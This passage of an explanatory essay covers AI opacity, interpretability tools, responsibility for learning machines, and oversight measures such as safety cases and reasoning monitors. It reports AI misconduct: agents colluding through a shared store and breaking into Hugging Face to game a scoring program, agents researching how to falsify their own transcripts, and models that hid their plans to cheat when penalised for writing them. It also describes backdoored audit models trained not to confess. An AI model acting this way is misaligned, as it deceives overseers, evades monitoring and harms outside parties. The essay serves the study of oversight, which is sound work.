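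Ablation then showed that some patterns that predicted a rule actually suppressed it, so the network followed the rule in spite of them. The forecasts were good even though the obvious explanation, that these patterns caused the network to follow the rule, was wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) relies more directly on causes. It first identifies the mechanism a model uses to answer familiar questions correctly, then predicts that the model will be right on an unfamiliar question if the same mechanism is at work.

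For larger models and more natural behaviour, the best test so far found no benefit from reading the mechanism. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd responses from language models, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that the results would run from 2 to 9, when they actually run from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

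The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted an edit as having an effect if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by at most 15. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that describe the target model's activations in words. None of the tools improved its forecasts over reading the conversation alone. This held when models from OpenAI and Google made the forecasts, and after another model spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool.

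The tools' outputs usually included both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's outputs stated a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. The study also limited the tools to reading, since a forecaster who could intervene might simply run the experiment. Its results therefore don't count against methods like the Texas swap, which depend on intervening.

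The explanation of Gemma's mistake predicts very well, and it came entirely from changing prompts and counting answers. So an explanation can greatly improve prediction without anyone reading the network's internals.

Another way to score these tools is to plant a fault in a model and see whether they help an investigator find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the target continues them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

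Tools that read or altered the internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One tool, meant to push the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could often produce the right clue without the investigator using it, because the clue was lost among irrelevant output or the investigator did not understand it.

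Li and colleagues had an advantage that may explain much of the difference. They knew which rules were possible and could learn from hundreds of networks what each rule looks like inside a network. Someone investigating a single language model has no list of possible faults and no large set of similar models with each fault.

### What can interpretability promise?

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for much more work on interpretability. He wrote that developers can add filters to a model, but users can trick it into giving out dangerous information in a huge number of ways, which can only be discovered by trial. If people could look inside the model, they might systematically block all such tricks and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. He also wrote that companies keep models out of some high-stakes work, for instance in finance, because nobody can fully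 set limits on their behaviour.

Amodei is right that trial and error cannot settle the matter. The bracket circuit is a small example of what he hopes for, because knowing its mechanism revealed a whole class of errors at once. But that circuit performs one simple task in a network built to be readable. No one has yet come close to listing all the ways to trick a commercial model.

A few days after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition and now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a much more pessimistic one. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. According to a published abstract of the post, his reasons are that the methods make errors, that researchers have no known correct answers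 to check the results against, and that it is very hard to prove that deception is absent. Finding a deceptive plan is a definite result, but a tool that finds none may simply have missed it.

Nanda thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could get around behavioural tests too, so he doesn't suggest relying on them instead. In an interview later that year, he said he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but didn't expect anything else to either. He recommends combining several imperfect methods.

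How much a tool for reading internals adds to behavioural tests depends on whether the two miss the same models. Suppose that the tests miss 10% of deceptive models and the tool misses 30%. If they fail independently, only 3% will get past both. If every deceptive model that gets past the tests also gets past the tool, the combination still misses 10%. Even a fairly unreliable tool is therefore worth having if it catches what the tests miss, as the Jacobian lens seems to do when a model recognises a test without saying so.

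In reply to Nanda's post, one reader suggested that interpretability could help check whether a model's written reasoning matches what it computes. Another doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince others that the model was deceptive, and noted that such evidence does not obviously make it safe to use a model already known to be scheming.

Nanda has since changed his research. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, he thinks the most ambitious version of the field, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is probably dead. He told Wiblin he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple and dull but work. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole models in favour of tasks where it can check whether a method helps.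 One of his examples was Anthropic's work on test recognition in a Claude Sonnet model, where adding a fixed pattern to the activations had been more effective than complex methods.

The results of 2026 mostly support Nanda on reliability. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had been good at finding planted faults in earlier studies, but did not help with behaviour that nobody had planted. The workspace study is the best recent evidence for Amodei's side, because it revealed harmful behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. It cannot provide the guarantee he wants, because the lens could miss a plan that the model represents outside the workspace or in terms that no single token names.

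## What does opacity change for those who oversee a machine or answer for it?

In 1960 two men disagreed in the journal *Science* about how much control people can expect to have over a machine that learns. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. One of his examples was IBM's checkers program, which reviewed its past games and changed how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

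That man, Arthur Samuel, replied in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* records him insisting that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel's claim is about what determines the machine's behaviour, so his losing to it at checkers doesn't refute the claim. His program, its starting weights and the games it played could determine every later weight without his knowing what those weights would be. But in this sense people have "put in" every consequence of the rules, including those nobody has worked out, so the claim doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to switch the machine off.

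Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But he was concerned that a machine that works much faster than they do may have finished before they understand it. He compared its overseers to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to overseers who don't know when to press it.

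A rough formula shows where understanding comes in. If a machine does damage at a steady rate r, then

damage before correction = r · (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. At 10,000 bottles a day, he would have about 1.8 million bottles he couldn't sell. A switch that stops the line when the warehouse is full would have saved him, even if he never found out why the program kept going. Understanding matters most when no such switch exists or when stopping is dangerous.

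Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that events had shown them to be largely unjustified. He approved of Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of the machine were those of our own stupidities in material form. That remark fits the 1960 article better than Samuel allowed, because the factory owner asked for the wrong thing and got it.

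### Who is to blame if nobody could have known?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that Samuel's way of tracing everything a machine does back to a programmer no longer settles who is responsible when the machine learns. It is fair to blame people for an outcome, he says, only if they had suitable control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control. The operator is responsible if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

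One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator did nothing wrong. The manufacturer can point out that the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so nobody there could have predicted this. Even a proof that the lifts will eventually reach the best possible average waiting time doesn't rule out such errors, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed, and that society can't avoid the problem by giving up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the work.

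Matthias includes evolved systems and ranks them by how much control their designers keep. With a genetic algorithm, the designer at least chooses the symbols that make up a candidate and decides what they mean. With genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, he thinks the designer loses even that control.

Matthias explicitly sets determinism aside, arguing that the practical problem is the same however that debate turns out. He is right to do so, since the manufacturer could not have known about the 34th floor either way.

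The most common reply is to place the blame on an earlier decision. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but he knew he might have one, weighed that against his wish to drive, and got in. The chapter holds him responsible for the injury, and treats a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon in the same way. The commander cannot know which civilian the weapon might kill or when, but he knows weapons of this kind can kill civilians.

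The disagreement is about how precisely someone must be able to foresee an outcome to answer for it. Matthias asks whether the maker could have predicted the specific error in the specific situation. In the chapter, the question is only whether the user could have foreseen errors of that kind, which is a much easier test to meet.

Matthias argues in a footnote that statistics don't help settle who is responsible, because the fact that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error. But his own example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer suggests that statistics do help. He excuses its programmer for false alarms because the programmer had deliberately allowed more of them to make missed cancers very unlikely, and had made the machine's limits clear. That is a judgement about error rates. If a clinic screens 10,000 healthy people with a program that wrongly flags 2%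 of them, it should expect about 200 false alarms. Whoever approved the program accepted those false alarms, even though no one could tell in advance which people would be wrongly flagged.

In another footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling such lifts without proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it seems to be the main one for most practical purposes. Makers who can't predict a machine in detail can still be careless about testing it, or dishonest about the results.

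The reply has limits too. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* allows that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm. It also names the user, including the occupant of a self-driving car, as the most obvious culprit. That seems harsh, because the occupant usually has only the manufacturer's word for how the car behaves, whereas the driver with epilepsy knew about his own illness. If the person who takes the risk depends on somebody else for the facts, much of the blame should go to whoever held the test records.

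The chapter adds that a gap might not matter much even if it existed. One reason to blame people is to prevent a repeat, and an engineer can often do that by repairing the system, without punishing anyone. Opacity is a bigger problem for this argument than for the one about blame. The chapter acknowledges that a system may have so many layers that its designer cannot find the fault. Retraining might remove the symptom, but training a model on insecure code has shown that a narrow change can have broad effects. It is much harder to be sure that a machine nobody understands has been repaired than to blame somebody for deploying it.

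### Two requirements in official documents

Policy documents have begun to ask for prediction and understanding separately. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sets out both demands on military AI: a system should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. He also asks how predictable and how understandable a weapon must be in a given use, which implies that the answer can vary. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, says that diplomats had been debating "predictable" and "understandable" systems without being clear about what either word meant.

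A demand that a weapon be understandable can't replace a demand that it be predictable, or vice versa. Anyone can understand an ordinary landmine's pressure plate and detonator, but the soldier who buries the mine can't predict who will step on it. A network that recognises tanks might have the opposite problem, with an excellent record on the test range although nobody knows which features it relies on. That record is a poor guide in war, because the enemy will change the appearance of its tanks if it can. An officer who knew that the network relied on the shape of the turret, for example, could at least guess which disguises would defeat it.

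*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, lists understandability, predictability and reliability among the separate dimensions of transparency. The distinction matters because a government that promises "transparent" weapons could keep its promise by publishing accuracy figures while knowing nothing about how the weapons select a target.

The European Union's AI Act separates the properties in a similar way for civilian systems, though it doesn't cover military ones. Articles 13 and 14 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. Article 13 requires the company that supplies a system (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could reduce its accuracy.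 They must also describe any features that help to explain its output, but only where applicable.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

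Neither article requires anyone to know what the weights of a network do. They require knowledge of how it behaves, like a dog trainer's knowledge of which commands a dog obeys and when it gets nervous. That is probably sensible, since a stricter rule would exclude nearly every large network. But it leaves Wiener's problem to Article 14, whose stop button is of little use to a person who notices odd behaviour an hour late. Article 13 helps more with assigning blame. If a provider has to disclose a system's known limits, a deployer who ignores them can't claim ignorance, and a provider who conceals them can't pass the blame on.

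These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer by itself. The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

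OpenAI had given the agents exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, and each agent was supposed to work alone. By mistake, some of the exercises were impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents with impossible exercises discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce answers that would have passed, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked.

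As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to get past.

Nobody seems to have forecast this sequence, and one of the investigators titled a personal account on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Yet most steps are easy to follow afterwards. The investigators could explain them because they had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, and a copy of the main message board.

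They checked how complete this record was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but because parts of many transcripts were missing, they had a record of only a little over 90% of it.

The reconstruction has other gaps:

- The investigators could not put questions to the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
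- The agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries, all of them small and obvious tests as far as the investigators could see. They found no case of an agent deleting evidence successfully but could not exclude it.
- No human could read so much text in the time, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to other AI agents. These sometimes made serious mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not exclude that it had misled them on purpose.
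- The training of the models was outside the scope of the investigation, as was a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems.

The first gap matters because an investigator with a working copy of the model could have run it again without the impossible exercises, or told it truthfully how the scoring worked, to see whether the attack still happened. Thompson and Layzell could still test their circuit by sending it another pulse. Without such experiments, the account of the attack is a plausible explanation of its causes, supported by what the agents wrote at the time.

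According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry would have to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies deal with the cause. METR expects this could take weeks or months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also points to what OpenAI had still not disclosed when the reports came out.

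The dates support Wiener rather well. The main message board started on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. The attack began on 11 July. METR's investigators arrived on 29 July and published their report on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but METR does not know why, so the early endings are not evidence that anyone had understood what was happening and intervened.

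In terms of blame, the incident looks more like the case of the driver with epilepsy than that of Matthias's lift. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, so it had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Several researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Anyone could see that the isolation had to hold, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face in particular. It is unclear from the report whether those who approved the tests knew about the earlier boards.

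### What overseers can require

Anyone responsible for a machine that nobody can read has several measures available, and they make up for different kinds of ignorance.

| Requirement | Ignorance it deals with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the design to forms that people or programs can check | What the machine will do with inputs nobody has tried | Whether the property that was checked is the right one |
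| Put a simple, verified safeguard around the complex part | When to step in, if nobody can follow the complex part in time | Harm that the safeguard can't sense or undo |
| Test under a wider range of conditions | How often it fails, and which surroundings matter | Conditions nobody thought of, and very rare failures |
| Analyse the mechanism with one question in mind | The answer to that question | Everything else about the mechanism |
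| Limit the use | None, but fewer unknown situations arise | Whether people keep to the limits |

The first requirement is the strongest where it can be met. The engineers who received AlphaEvolve's change to an arithmetic circuit could check the circuit without reading the network that proposed the change. Sometimes a checkable form sacrifices little accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that courts, for example, should not use opaque programs to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, she and her colleagues found that a few rules about age, sex and the number of earlier offences did about as well as a commercial program whose workings were secret. Anyone can read such rules and object to them, for instance because they treat men and women differently.

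Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* points out that a legal duty to explain what autonomous weapons do would rule out some kinds of system altogether. (Article 36 is a group that campaigns on weapons, unrelated to the AI Act.) That is a loss if an opaque system would have done the job better. The loss may be justified for a weapon, but accepting it for a program that translates menus would be absurd, and nobody has found a way to write such a duty for a general-purpose chatbot so that compliance can be checked.

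The complex part can remain opaque under the second requirement. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described how a complicated controller might run a machine while a simple one, which engineers can fully verify, stands by as a backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state it could not recover from.

Suppose that an evolved program steers a warehouse cart whose motor cannot exceed 3 metres a second. The brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres a second every second, and a separate monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second. If v is the top speed, t the time between measurements and b the braking rate, the cart needs at most

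v · t + v²/(2b) = 3 · 0.1 + 9/4 = 2.55 metres

to stop. If the monitor applies the brakes whenever the free distance is less than that, the cart won't hit anything that stands still, whatever the evolved program does. An engineer has to understand the brakes, the sensor and one line of arithmetic. In terms of Wiener's problem, the time needed to understand the program has dropped out.

This works because a stationary cart is safe and the danger is easy to measure. An aircraft can't stop in midair, and nobody can recall a stolen password. People also need to check that a safeguard works. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they shared a software store that, as METR understands it, was not designed to keep its users apart. Security engineers routinely check ordinary software for this kind of problem, and finding it beforehand would not have required any insight into a neural network.

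Wider testing is the usual choice where neither of the first two requirements is practicable. However, n clean trials still allow a failure rate of about 3/n, and that limit holds only if the trials resemble real use. Partial analysis can make up for some of this. Thompson and Layzell could argue from an incomplete account of their circuit that it would not drift over months, which no test of reasonable length could have shown. An overseer who commissions such an analysis should first specify the question to be answered, because current methods can't fully explain a large model and a general request to "explain the model" has no clear stopping point.

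Limits on use are often the cheapest measure. They also restore something like the operating manual that Matthias thought learning machines had made impossible. A manufacturer may be unable to predict what a lift system will learn, but it can set a rule in ordinary code that nobody waits longer than five minutes while a lift is in service. The manufacturer can then promise this in the manual and answer for it. Matthias's objection that statistics are no guarantee doesn't apply, because the limit holds for every trip and the learning program can't change it.

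### Arguing that a system is safe

Overseers can also ask the developer to explain in writing why these measures are enough. The nuclear and offshore oil industries call such a document a safety case. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular surroundings. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Unlike a checklist, which records whether the operator has done certain things, a safety case requires the operator to argue that those things are enough, and critics can challenge each step of the argument.

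*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system would not cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Opacity weakens the argument from controls least, because that argument is mostly about locks, permissions and monitors. It weakens the claim that a capable system would not misbehave much more, because the evidence is either test results, which the system may have influenced by recognising the tests, or a reading of its internals that nobody can yet make complete.

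Developers of language models also have evidence from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. The monitorability of this reasoning is how well a reader can tell from it what the model is doing or about to do. The reasoning let METR say why agents had joined the attack as well as when. Because it is ordinary text, a second model can read it while the first is still working. Such monitoring is one of the few remedies for opacity that might be fast enough to satisfy Wiener.

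A model's written reasoning leaves out some of what the network computes. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The same year, researchers at OpenAI found that a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat largely stopped writing about them but went on cheating.

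In September 2026, OpenAI made statements about safety cases and about the reduced monitorability of the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model. Monitorability bears directly on safety cases. Suppose a monitor recognises 90% of the harmful plans that a model writes down. If the model writes down 90% of its harmful plans, the monitor catches 81 in a hundred and misses 19. If the model writes down only half of them, the monitor catches 45 and misses 55.

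An overseer who looked only at the monitor's log would see alarms fall by almost half and might conclude that the model had improved. A safety case that relies on there being few alarms also needs evidence of how often harmful plans appear in the model's reasoning. Testers can estimate this by checking whether the reasoning mentions misbehaviour in test tasks where they know the model misbehaved, though a model that recognises the test may write more or less than it otherwise would.
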